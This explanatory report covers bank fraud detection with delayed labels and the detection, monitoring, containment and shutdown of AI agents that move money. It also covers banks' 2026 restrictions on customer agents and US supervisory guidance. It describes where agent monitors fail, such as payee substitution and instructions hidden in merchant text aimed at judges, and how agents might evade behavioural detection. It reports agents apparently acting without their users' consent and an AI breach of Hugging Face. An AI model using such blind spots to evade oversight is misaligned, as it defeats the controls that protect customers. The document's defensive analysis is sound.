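Confirmed fraud is the best evidence of whether a fraud model still works, but it can take months to arrive. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, put the delay at one to six months. The researchers, who work for Mastercard and used its confidential data, trained one model on two months of a large issuer's card payments and then left it unchanged. Over the six-month test, its false positives tripled and the share of fraud by value that it caught fell by 56%. With a six-month delay, a bank that relied on confirmed labels might not have learned of a failure in the fourth month until the tenth.

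Even a week's delay in labelling payments measurably weakens fraud detection. In the 2014–15 data, a model trained on correct labels for the latest week found an average of 30 compromised cards among the 100 riskiest, while a model trained on labels a week older found 25. The first model is an ideal, since no bank can label every payment immediately.

Several faster signals can fill part of the gap:

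- **Analysts' verdicts** often arrive the same day. They cover only the payments the model flagged, so they reveal a rise in false alarms but very little about missed fraud.
- **Early disputes** are useful if the bank compares weeks at the same age. Suppose a fifth of fraud reports normally arrive within seven days of the purchase. If last week's payments have already led to 60 reports, the bank can expect about 300 in the end. The estimate fails if customers start to complain faster or slower.
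- **Test payments with known answers** can pass through a copy of the live system every day. If a fault stops the device data from arriving, their scores change at once.
- **Random checks** correct for payments that never get a label. As *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains, a delay unrelated to the model's decisions only makes an estimate late, but missing labels for refused payments make it biased. Approving a small random sample of refusals, as described for training, therefore helps monitoring too.

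Sethi and colleagues tested a more elaborate signal. They used one month of labelled payments to train a second model to predict which payments the fraud model would get wrong. The monitor raises an alert if, for example, the predicted number of false positives rises 25% above its starting level. It raised an alert in month four on both datasets, while the statistical tests they compared it with took until month five or six. They did not test the PSI. Neither dataset stayed stable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. On the card payments, the second model estimated a 34% fall in the value of fraud caught, when the real fall was 56%. Since the second model learns from the fraud model's past mistakes, a new kind of fraud could evade both.

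### When the customer's agent does the typing

Many banks also score how a customer uses their website or app, including typing rhythm, device and movement between pages. These scores can help detect a thief who has the customer's password, because the thief usually types differently. An AI agent acting for the customer usually does too, so the bank may mistake it for a thief.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students on a test website where they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into forms. Claude usually filled a field without pressing any keys. The other three typed with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far faster and more regularly than the students. A classifier using such behaviour identified the students and each agent almost perfectly. Browser and device details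 worked less well, because several agents shared them. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

The agents in that experiment were not trying to hide, and the students all came from one university. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) included agents that tried to evade detection. Two features, how often the mouse moved and how often the pointer jumped straight to a click, were enough to catch all of them with at least 99% precision. However, the signal came from the software that operates the browser, so a developer could probably remove it by generating more natural mouse movements.

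Detecting an AI agent does not show whether the customer or a thief sent it. Some banks may not notice agents at all. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* quotes Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, who built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his bank would distinguish their activity from his own.

Companies that sell fraud detection disagree about which signals still work when customers delegate to AI agents. Transmit Security's *Blinded by the Agent* (2025) claims that behavioural checks break down and that device fingerprints are rapidly becoming less reliable. SEON's *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer* claims that device history is still useful, as are the age of an email address and the risk associated with an IP address. Both companies have a commercial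 interest in their claims, and the excerpts include no measurements to support them. The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that both could be right about different agents. Five of the seven agents ran on the user's own computer and mostly reported its details, while ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran on their providers' machines, so a fingerprint would not describe the customer's device.

Banks and card networks mostly propose combining more kinds of evidence. Visa recommends analysing transaction patterns, device data and location together, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Says Login Isn’t Enough as AI Enters the Checkout Flow*. Meena Athinathan of the consultancy Cognizant, who spoke alongside Ward, wants banks to route agents through one controlled entry point. There they would confirm who the customer is, which agent is acting for her, whether it has permission, and whether she intended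 what it did. Signatures and mandates help verify the agent and its permission, but the customer's intention is much harder to check. A separate entry point would also let the bank compare the behaviour of Ruth's agent with the agent's own history instead of with hers.

The only measured result for this approach comes from a simulation. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) added information about the agent to a fraud model, which then detected 72% of attacks by compromised agents with valid credentials. Real attackers may behave differently from simulated ones.

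### Automated monitors of agent actions

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in the time a person needs to read one, so companies use software to monitor agents. Some monitors apply fixed rules to each call, while others use a language model to judge the agent's behaviour. Monitors can only detect problems that show up in the data they receive. For example, a monitor that receives only the agent's stated reasoning cannot detect a payment to someone other than the recipient named in that reasoning.

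Srivastava and Paul tested detectors on twenty kinds of fraud. Both work for Gordon AI, which developed the detectors. They set the detectors to flag no more than about 10% of honest sessions, and in the main test the detectors flagged 6.5%.

| What happened in the session | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The agent's claimed identity was false | 100% |
| Someone reused a payment identifier | 96% |
| A payment exceeded the agent's limit | 90% |
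| Spending rose in small steps | 89% |
| The agent split a payment to stay under its limit | 53% |
| Someone substituted the payee | 6% |
| A genuine seller charged 15% to 70% too much | 3% |
| Nothing was wrong | 6.5% |

The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the twenty kinds of fraud, though with only about 30 sessions for each kind, small differences mean little. Overcharging is hard to detect because honest prices also move. About 15% of honest purchases cost at least 15% more than the quoted price, so a stricter rule would stop many of them. A substituted payee is easier to stop with a mandate that lists the permitted payees. The detectors were very good at finding accidents, flagging 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by mistake.

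Four of the twenty frauds leave traces in the agent's reasoning or instructions. A language-model judge caught 26% of these but also flagged 13.3% of honest sessions. A simpler program that looked for suspicious patterns caught 20% with no false alarms. Garak, a widely used security scanner, caught none because it looks for attempts to make a model break its rules, not payment fraud.

Fixed rules can produce many false alarms too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors, which check recorded actions against precisely written rules, caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. *NEXUS* (2026), another rule-based monitor, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 on one public test, but 0.59 on a test in which harmful and harmless tasks used the same tools. This overlap is normal in a bank, where an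 honest payment and a theft use the same payment tool.

To separate them, a monitor needs the session history and the same source labels that protect a chatbot's tools. Paying an account number that appears only in a stranger's email is suspicious, but the monitor can detect this only if the log records where the number came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats such reliable records as a precondition for enforcing any rule that depends on earlier steps. Ordinary code outside the agent should write these records, as with the product records in A-VIP.

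A monitor that checks a chatbot's answers against tool results can't catch a chatbot that claims to have looked up a customer's balance but never called the tool, because there is no result to compare. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports this limitation in its own monitor. One of that monitor's checks was also wrong about three times in four, partly because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented figures. Language-model judges read the same merchant text as the agent, so instructions hidden in that text can target them too.

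The cost of reviewing alerts limits what these monitors can do for small payments. The agents in Srivastava and Paul's records mostly bought online services, at a median price of $0.007. A human review cost about a dollar, or 143 times as much, so the operator has to rely on automatic limits for purchases that small. A review of Ruth's £140 grinder is affordable, provided that the monitor does not flag as many as one in fifteen honest purchases.

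### The privacy cost of full logs

A complete record of a customer's chatbot conversations may include their salary, their debts and an illness that made them miss a payment. A full log of an AI agent's activity may also contain the customer's emails and everything they considered buying. Thieves could target the log, and curious staff could be tempted to read it. It may also hold data about people who never dealt with the bank, such as a friend who emailed the customer.

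A bank can reduce the sensitive data exposed in its monitoring logs and still keep most of their value. For routine events, it can record the ID of the document the agent opened and leave the text in the system that already protects it. It can keep full conversations only for blocked replies, complaints and a small random sample. It can also put names and account numbers in a separate store that few people can open.

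Replacing identifiers with a hash, or digital fingerprint, also helps. Wang and colleagues did this with their participants' internet addresses before storing them. A plain hash is weak protection because the older, still common address format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. The bank should include a secret key in the hash and store that key separately from the log.

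Deleting logs early is the surest way to protect the data in them, but fraud reports can arrive after the logs are deleted. If the bank erases agent records after 30 days and Ruth disputes the grinder purchase after two months, the evidence of what the agent did is gone. A bank could instead delete the text of conversations after a few weeks and keep the mandate, the tool calls and the payment result until the dispute period ends.

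## Limiting and reversing the damage when a control fails

Money can leave an account before anyone reads an alert. Containment restricts what a system can reach or do, which limits the damage when something fails. The bank sets these restrictions in advance, without needing to know what will go wrong. A £200 payment cap works the same way whether hidden instructions hijacked an agent, a thief copied its key or a programmer made a mistake.

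Suppose Ruth's bank runs an agent that settles small disputes, such as hers over the £140 grinder. The agent reads the complaint and the shop's reply, and can refund up to £200 at a time. A criminal then finds a way to make it send refunds to his own accounts.

### How much one credential can lose

If the agent can make ten payments a minute and the bank takes 15 minutes to detect the theft and stop it, the largest possible loss is:

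```
£200 × 10 payments a minute × 15 minutes = £30,000
```

The maximum loss depends on how long the agent keeps making payments, including any time after the first alert. If the analyst who sees the alert spends another 15 minutes looking for someone with the authority to stop the agent, the maximum loss doubles to £60,000.

A daily cap of £1,000 cuts the maximum loss to £1,000 a day. Five payments can reach the cap within half a minute, so an alarm that comes later doesn't reduce that day's loss. Detection still matters over longer periods, because a thief who goes unnoticed for a week can take £7,000.

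The bank also has to count spending against the £1,000 cap correctly. If the cap resets at midnight, a thief can take £1,000 just before and another £1,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this. If the bank counts by credential, an agent that obtains a second credential can spend another £1,000, so the bank should count by agent and by the account the money leaves. If two payments arrive together, the payment system may check both against the same remaining £200 and approve both, so it has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

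These bounds apply to one agent. If the bank runs 50 copies, they share a model and instructions, and probably any flaw in them:

```
payment cap only:     50 × £30,000 = £1,500,000
with the daily cap:   50 × £1,000  =    £50,000
```

S&P Global's *AI and banking* lists the "herding of automated actions" among the risks of agentic AI, and a flaw shared by all copies of an agent is an especially bad case. The bank can add a daily cap on the copies' combined refunds. If they normally refund £12,000 on a busy day, a cap of £20,000 leaves some room and limits the day's loss to £20,000. But a thief who uses up the cap also stops refunds to honest customers until staff step in.

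Limiting where the money can go may help more than limiting the amount. If the refund tool can pay only the card that made the disputed purchase, a criminal cannot send money to a new account. He could still dispute purchases on his own card, but if the tool allows one refund per purchase, up to its price, he can recover only what he spent. The bank can also restrict the agent to hours when staff are on duty, so that a theft does not continue overnight.

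### Fewer permissions and fewer ways out

*Least privilege* means giving each agent only the access its job requires. For payments, this mostly means separating permission to read an account from permission to pay from it. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* gives a hypothetical example of what can happen without this separation. A customer asks an agent to buy something with a credit card that has no credit left, and the agent moves money from another of her accounts to complete the purchase. If the agent could only read that account, the purchase would fail and she would have to decide what to do.

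Short-lived credentials reduce the time a thief can use a stolen copy, but a cap on payments is still needed. At ten £200 payments a minute, a thief could take £120,000 before a one-hour credential expires. Keeping the payment credential in a separate program that checks each request is safer still, because the agent never holds it.

An agent with read-only access to Ruth's records can still leak them if it can contact any website. *Isolated execution* runs the agent in its own restricted environment, where it cannot open other agents' files or the bank's other systems. The bank deletes this environment after each task, along with anything an attacker left there. A *network allow-list* lets the agent contact only the listed addresses. The refund agent needs to contact only its language model, the dispute records and the payment service.

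American Banker describes researchers who noticed unusual outbound traffic while agents were running code. The traffic was not part of the agents' instructions, and their tasks did not require it. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

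If an allow-list includes an email service, the agent can send data to anyone with an email address, so the bank also has to restrict recipients. A short allow-list is impractical for a shopping agent, which has to visit unfamiliar shops. Its provider can instead separate the part that browses from the part that pays.

Some banks already limit their agents in these ways. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in 2025 that the US bank BNY had one agent that validated payment instructions and another that found security flaws and wrote fixes. Neither had broad access to company information, and the second needed a manager's approval for each fix.

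### When a person has to approve

A bank can require human approval for payments that exceed a certain amount, go to a new payee, or cannot be reversed. The amount alone is a poor trigger, because a £150 refund to the card that made the purchase is fairly safe, while a £20 transfer to an unknown account may be a thief testing whether a transfer will go through. The limit should also apply to a running total, so that an attacker cannot avoid approval by splitting a payment into smaller ones.

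The approver needs to see the exact amount, the payee's name and account number, whether the bank has paid that account before, and whether it could get the money back. The screen should also show where the account number came from, since a number from an email that arrived today deserves more suspicion than one from the customer's saved details. As on AP2's trusted surface, ordinary code has to fill in this screen, using the bank's records. The approval should cover only that payment, and if nobody answers, the payment should not go out.

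People who see too many requests may start to approve them out of habit. Some of the best-known evidence comes from hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, which shows that dismissing warnings can become normal. Many of those overrides were probably right, because many alerts were irrelevant, so the figures do not show how many dangers the clinicians missed.

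An approver at a bank could face similar conditions. If one request in 5,000 is fraudulent and she handles 100 a day, she will see a fraudulent one about once every ten working weeks. The bank can check whether she is still paying attention by adding fake requests that she should refuse and that move no real money. If she approves them, the bank should reduce the number of requests she handles before it blames her.

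Banks have so far leaned towards more human approval. Finadium's *Evident*, a summary of a brief by the research firm Evident, says BNY and Capital One keep people involved at every step, even when they launch agents. Deloitte, a consultancy, argues that involving a person at every step could defeat the purpose of using an agent and may even be counterproductive.

Speed is the best argument for automated checks. An agent that makes ten payments a minute makes 600 an hour, and a person who spends two minutes on each can review 30 an hour, so the bank would need 20 reviewers for one agent. A program can compare every payment with the cap and the list of permitted payees in milliseconds, at any hour.

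A program checks only the conditions somebody wrote into it, so it would let through a refund that met every condition but rested on a forged receipt. Using a language model to judge such cases brings back the risk of manipulation, and letting the model act on its judgement can cause new problems. In American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center*, speakers Gupta and Mittal say AI made security analysts faster when it summarised and linked evidence, but created new incidents when it made decisions or acted on alerts.

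It is reasonable to let software stop any payment but let only a person release an unusual one, because an honest payment stopped by mistake is delayed, while money released by mistake may be lost for good. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that AI's main value in fraud prevention is to detect uncertainty early and deliberately slow risky payments, which gives people more time to judge them. Delays can also cause harm, especially if the payment is somebody's rent, so every hold needs a deadline and a person responsible for it.

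### Shutting an agent down

Once the bank suspects that the refund agent is sending money to a criminal, it should act before it knows why:

1. **Stop new actions.** The payment service refuses all requests from every copy of the agent. Closing the agent's own program is not enough, because another copy may be running and earlier requests may still be in a queue.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The bank cancels the agent's tokens and keys, including any that can obtain new ones. Some systems may accept an old token until it expires, so the bank also blocks the agent's identity there. It replaces any password the agent could read.
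3. **Hold pending payments.** Some refunds will have passed every check but not yet left the bank. Staff hold them all, then release those they can confirm from records the agent could not change.
4. **Fall back to rules or staff.** A fixed rule might refund disputes under £20 to the original card while staff handle the rest. If the agent settled 800 disputes a day and a person can settle 40, the bank needs 20 trained people or a plan for which customers will wait.
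5. **Preserve the logs.** Before anyone restarts or deletes the agent's environment, the bank copies its instructions, model version, temporary files and tool calls. It also suspends routine deletion.
6. **Reconcile.** Staff compare the agent's records with the payment system and the bank's accounts. If the agent requested 150 refunds and the bank paid 147, they have to trace the other three. Each refund needs its own identifier, or a restarted agent might repeat requests that had already gone through.

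Several people can work on these steps at once. The logs should already be going to a store the agent cannot alter. The person on duty must be able to take the first step without a senior manager's permission, because each minute of delay can cost £2,000 in the example without a daily cap. A false alarm usually costs much less, since the bank can restart the agent after an hour of late refunds.

The bank should practise the shutdown with test payments and measure the time from the alert to the last payment that gets through. It can then use that time in the loss calculation instead of a guess.

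### Why instant payments are hard to recover

If a card payment turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer can start a chargeback. With an instant transfer, the receiving bank makes the money available within seconds, and the sending bank cannot take it back. It has to ask the receiving bank to return it, and that bank can freeze only what remains in the account.

A thief will usually have moved the money on, perhaps through several banks or into cash or cryptocurrency. The first receiving account may be empty after the 15 minutes in the refund example. Even if the money is still in an account, the account holder may be innocent, such as someone who sold the thief a car, so the receiving bank cannot return the money just because another bank asks.

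Banks are more likely to limit losses if they warn each other quickly. In the United States, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from civil liability when they share certain customer and transaction data. The Dallas Fed says this sharing lets them freeze accounts or stop fraudulent payments in real time. Sharing helps only while there is still money to freeze, so a short delay before an agent's first payment to a new account is often more effective than a fast recall afterwards.

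Reimbursement compensates the victim but leaves the stolen money with the thief. Callsign, which sells identity checks to banks, notes that the UK's reimbursement scheme for bank-transfer scams covers up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives both a reason to stop the payment. Losses to these scams reached £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% in a year, according to UK Finance figures cited by Callsign.

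### Why a bank cannot simply switch off its fraud model

Unlike switching off the refund agent, which delays refunds, switching off a fraud model lets payments continue with one less defence. The bank in the monitoring example handles a million payments a day, including 1,000 frauds of £200 each, and its model catches 900 of them. Without the model, the bank would lose another £180,000 a day, or £7,500 an hour, and more once criminals noticed. Refusing all payments instead would block 999,000 legitimate ones a day.

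A faulty model is therefore often better than none. If somebody has poisoned the model so that it classes the grinder shop's payments as legitimate, the bank can keep it running and add a rule that sends those payments to an analyst. If the whole model is unreliable, the bank can return to an earlier version or use fixed rules. Rules that caught only half the frauds would cost £80,000 a day more than the working model, but much less than having no fraud detection.

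To keep an older model ready as a fallback, the bank should run it on a copy of live payments, because it may rely on features that the bank no longer computes. If a broken data feed caused the failure, the older model may fail too, so at least some of the fallback rules should use only data in the payment message, such as the amount and the merchant's country. The bank can also lower its payment limits until the main model is working again.

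### How banks responded to customers' agents in 2026

Banks have much less control over agents that customers connect to their accounts themselves. In autumn 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal assistant that can connect to bank accounts, and several large banks restricted such agents over the following weeks. Most of the details below come from the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

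| Firm | What it said or did | What a customer's agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Said on 13 October that outside agents may not act inside accounts | Read data through providers such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Said on 16 October that third-party agents may not log in or make transactions | Read limited data through certain approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Said on 16 October that it blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Read data through planned connections that cannot move money |
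| Wells Fargo | Announced new terms for customers who use agents, effective 24 November | Use the account, unless the bank blocks the tool |

The National Law Review says that all four refuse to let agents log in with a customer's password, but its table lists no outright block at Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), supports the table. Under the new terms, the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and may restrict or block certain tools.

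Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a person authorises money leaving an account (International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*). In Canada, RBC, BMO and TD said they do not allow outside AI agents, while National Bank said it was watching developments (The Canadian Press' *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026)).

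Public concern grew on 22 October, when the news site Axios reported that banks had found AI agents inside customers' accounts. According to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*, Axios's unnamed sources said that some agents appeared to act independently of the customer and that some had contacted call centres. Reuters confirmed part of this the same day. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, by Nair, Basil and colleagues, cites two people who said that major banks were blocking agents, but attributes the claim about independent action to Axios. It also cites an industry source who said that some customers had shared their passwords and that banks typically flag and block the resulting transactions.

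There is fairly good evidence that agents logged in to accounts, but only weak evidence that they disobeyed their users. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell authorised agents from rogue ones. A bank that cannot see what the customer asked for can easily mistake an unusual request for disobedience. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents but said it had seen no rogue ones. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

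The investor David Sacks argued that most of the activity was customers sharing passwords, not a cyberattack. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes him but also relays an Axios reporter's account that some agents seemed to have got in without permission. The numbers may be small. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

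Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money. An agent could move a customer's savings from an account that pays about 0.1% into one that pays 3.3% to 5%. The National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. But the security argument doesn't depend on that motive. An agent with Ruth's password has all her permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did, so the bank can't set a separate cap for it. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, says banks are right to limit access until agents have verifiable credentials, which his organisation is helping to develop.

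Read-only access is a sound use of least privilege. Changing the terms of service moves the loss to the customer without making it smaller, so it does not contain the damage. Citigroup, Citizens and PNC have also made customers responsible for what their agents do, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Agents have reportedly contacted call centres, so a bank that blocks them on its website but lets a caller make the same transfer has left a way around the limit. Its caps should apply to the account however the request arrives.

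Banks are also making "day after" plans to secure accounts or restore customers' access quickly after a serious incident, according to Axios as quoted in The New Republic's *AI Bots Are Accessing People's Bank Accounts Unprompted*. If Ruth has given an agent her password, the bank can cut it off only by replacing the password and resetting her registered devices, which locks her out too. The National Law Review advises banks to prepare for requests to cut off an agent and to have staff record the agent's name and provider. An approved connection avoids the lockout. Sacks cites the one between American Express and Muse, which he says lets customers easily grant, limit and revoke an agent's access.

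## What financial supervisors expect

A bank chooses most of its own payment caps and shutdown procedures, but its supervisor can ask whether they are good enough. How far the supervisor can insist on changes depends on the kind of text it relies on. A bank that breaks *binding law* can face fines or lawsuits. *Supervisory guidance* describes what a supervisor regards as sound practice. Ignoring it is not an offence, but doing so can affect the conclusions of examiners, the officials who inspect banks. *Voluntary practice* is advice from a body that has no power over the bank.

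Most of what financial authorities published about AI in 2026 is guidance or voluntary practice, but older laws still apply, whatever technology a bank uses. If a chatbot tells a customer the wrong fee, the bank may have broken consumer law, just as if an employee had told them.

### American guidance on fraud models

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On 17 April 2026 they jointly replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) adopts the same guidance and withdraws several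 older documents, including one from 1997 on credit-scoring models.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies heavily on complex models.

Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A conventional fraud model fits this definition because it turns payment details into an estimate of risk. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider both new and fast-changing, so a bank's language-model chatbot falls outside the guidance. They also exclude fixed rules not based on such theory.

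Supervisory guidance can cover some of a fraud team's tools and leave out others. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank with an agent that proposed detection rules for analysts to approve. If that bank were American, SR 26-2 would cover its fraud model but not the agent. The guidance probably wouldn't cover a rule that refused foreign purchases from a new device above a daily limit either, unless the bank had used statistical analysis to set the limit. A thief has to get past both the model and the rules, so the bank should test them together, regardless of which ones the guidance covers.

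For models that SR 26-2 covers, the agencies expect more scrutiny when a model affects larger or more important decisions. A card issuer's main fraud model scores every purchase, so the issuer would struggle to justify calling it immaterial. Independent validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start using a model earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. This exception is useful in fraud detection, where a new kind of attack may cost more in a month than an unvalidated model would. The agencies also want banks to consider models that share data or assumptions, since these can fail at the same time. These expectations also apply to models from suppliers, even if the supplier keeps its code secret.

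SR 26-2 has unusually little force for supervisory guidance. The Federal Reserve states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor model management, such as never monitoring a fraud model, leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls for chatbots and agents using its own risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers have to resolve many of the concerns about agents themselves.

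### The OCC's framework for chatbots and agents

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54 and an accompanying framework on banks' use of "super intelligence". The US government adopted that term in an October executive order to replace "artificial intelligence", so it covers ordinary chatbots too. The framework is for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

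The OCC sorts sixteen components into six pillars: purpose (what the system may do), risk (what happens if it goes wrong), control (what prevents harm), oversight (who watches it and who is accountable for it), resilience (how the bank contains and repairs a failure) and assurance (how the bank knows its controls still work). Controls should become stricter as the possible consequences grow, even when the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

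The framework also has four illustrative risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors behind them: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain its outputs, and where the system came from. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) gives the OCC's examples for each tier:

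- Tier 1 (critical) includes autonomous payment agents, real-time credit decisions and the release of fraud holds.
- Tier 2 (high) includes messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative, and decisions on money-laundering alerts.
- Tier 3 (moderate) includes research help and document summaries that a person must review before use.
- Tier 4 (low) includes general questions from employees, with no customer data and no direct action.

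The placement of fraud holds fits the design in which software can stop any payment but only a person can release an unusual one. Ruth's chatbot is harder to place using the examples. It replies to her instead of contacting her first, so it is not clearly in Tier 2, but it reads her account data, so it cannot be in Tier 4. A bank would do better to work through the seven factors than to look for the closest example.

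#### Limits that somebody can test

The OCC wants banks to define in testable terms what a system may do, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For example, a program can check an agent's log against "Refunds up to $200, once per purchase, to the card that made it", but "Helps customers with disputes" is too vague to check.

An action outside those limits may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the agent pays a customer a $250 refund she is owed, but a limit should have stopped the payment. The same fault would let a fraudulent $250 refund through, so the bank should investigate the payment as it would a theft.

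Crowell & Moring also quote the OCC's warning against reducing a human reviewer's role to "a nominal click". Too many approval requests can lead reviewers to approve them without proper review, so an examiner might ask how many requests each reviewer handles and how often they refuse one.

#### Testing, audit and recovery

Conventional validation, done once before launch, may not be enough for these systems. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that a language model can respond differently to similar prompts, and that its supplier may change it often. The OCC encourages testing for changing behaviour, invented answers and hostile inputs. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) also lists red-teaming and language-model judges as methods. Some consequential, autonomous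 or fast-changing uses may warrant more frequent or thorough audits.

According to a second article in the National Law Review, the OCC identifies the familiar security threats of prompt injection, poisoning, model extraction and data leaks. The article also covers the records a bank would need to reconstruct an agent's important actions. A hijacked agent can keep running normally while it pays the wrong people, so a monitor that only checks whether the software is working would show no problem. The OCC therefore points to limits on the rate of actions, automatic cut-offs and tested fallback procedures.

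Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC singles out false statements by chatbots about fees, rates, account status and policies. After such an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each customer, and have someone independent confirm that it has put things right. The bank can do this only if its chatbot logs show who received the wrong answer.

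A bank generally remains responsible for a system it rents. Greenberg Traurig notes that this responsibility extends to the supplier's own suppliers, such as the company whose language model runs inside a bought chatbot. The bank may have no contract with that company, so it has to get notice of model changes and incidents through the chatbot's supplier.

The framework also briefly addresses customers' own AI agents. Crowell & Moring advise banks to assess their methods for identifying these agents, establishing what they may do, limiting their transactions and cutting off their access. Payment law still governs who pays for a disputed transfer.

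The framework sets no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for any tier. Mayer Brown describes its language as largely permissive, with many things a bank "may" document or "could" consider, so two examiners could reasonably accept different evidence for the same payment agent. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the national association for supervisors of state-chartered banks, published a separate AI framework for state examiners in September 2026.

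### How far American examiners can press

Examiners' main tool short of a formal penalty is a *matter requiring attention* (MRA), a written finding that a bank is expected to fix. The OCC and FDIC narrowed its use in a rule of 27 August 2026, which took effect on 2 November, two days before the OCC published its framework. Crowell & Moring explain that an MRA now requires an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's test of material financial risk. An examiner cannot issue one solely because a bank might break the law later, but a practice can meet the financial-risk test before any loss occurs.

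The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-41* (2026) tells examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documentation. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, makes the same case in PYMNTS's *OCC and FDIC Set New Test for Unsafe Bank Practices* and calls for a focus on substantive violations. The Federal Reserve had already told its examiners in November 2025 not to let procedures and paperwork distract them from material risks, and had brought back non-binding observations for lesser problems, according to Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles To Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025).

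Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked all three agencies to reverse the policies that limit examiners' powers. She argues that the policies leave banks more exposed to cyber threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

Suppose a bank with $30 billion in assets runs 50 copies of a refund agent, each able to refund up to $1,000 a day, and an examiner discovers that nobody has ever tested the shutdown procedure. The agents could lose at most $50,000 a day, or about $18 million in a year if nobody noticed, which is 0.06% of the bank's assets. The examiner would struggle to call this a material financial risk, and the bank has not broken any law yet. She could still make a non-binding observation, which the bank could ignore.

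Gould's side has a reasonable point about paperwork, because a bank can have a complete set of policies and still run a chatbot that leaks customer records. But an untested shutdown procedure is a weakness in the control itself, even if it first shows up as a gap in the documents. The same is true of many controls that matter for agents. Neglecting them does little harm until an attack, and even then the loss may not be material for a large bank. It may still matter to customers whose records leak or whose payments are misdirected. For them, the new standard's coverage of violations of law is probably more useful, since consumer protection and payment rules apply however small the bank's loss is.

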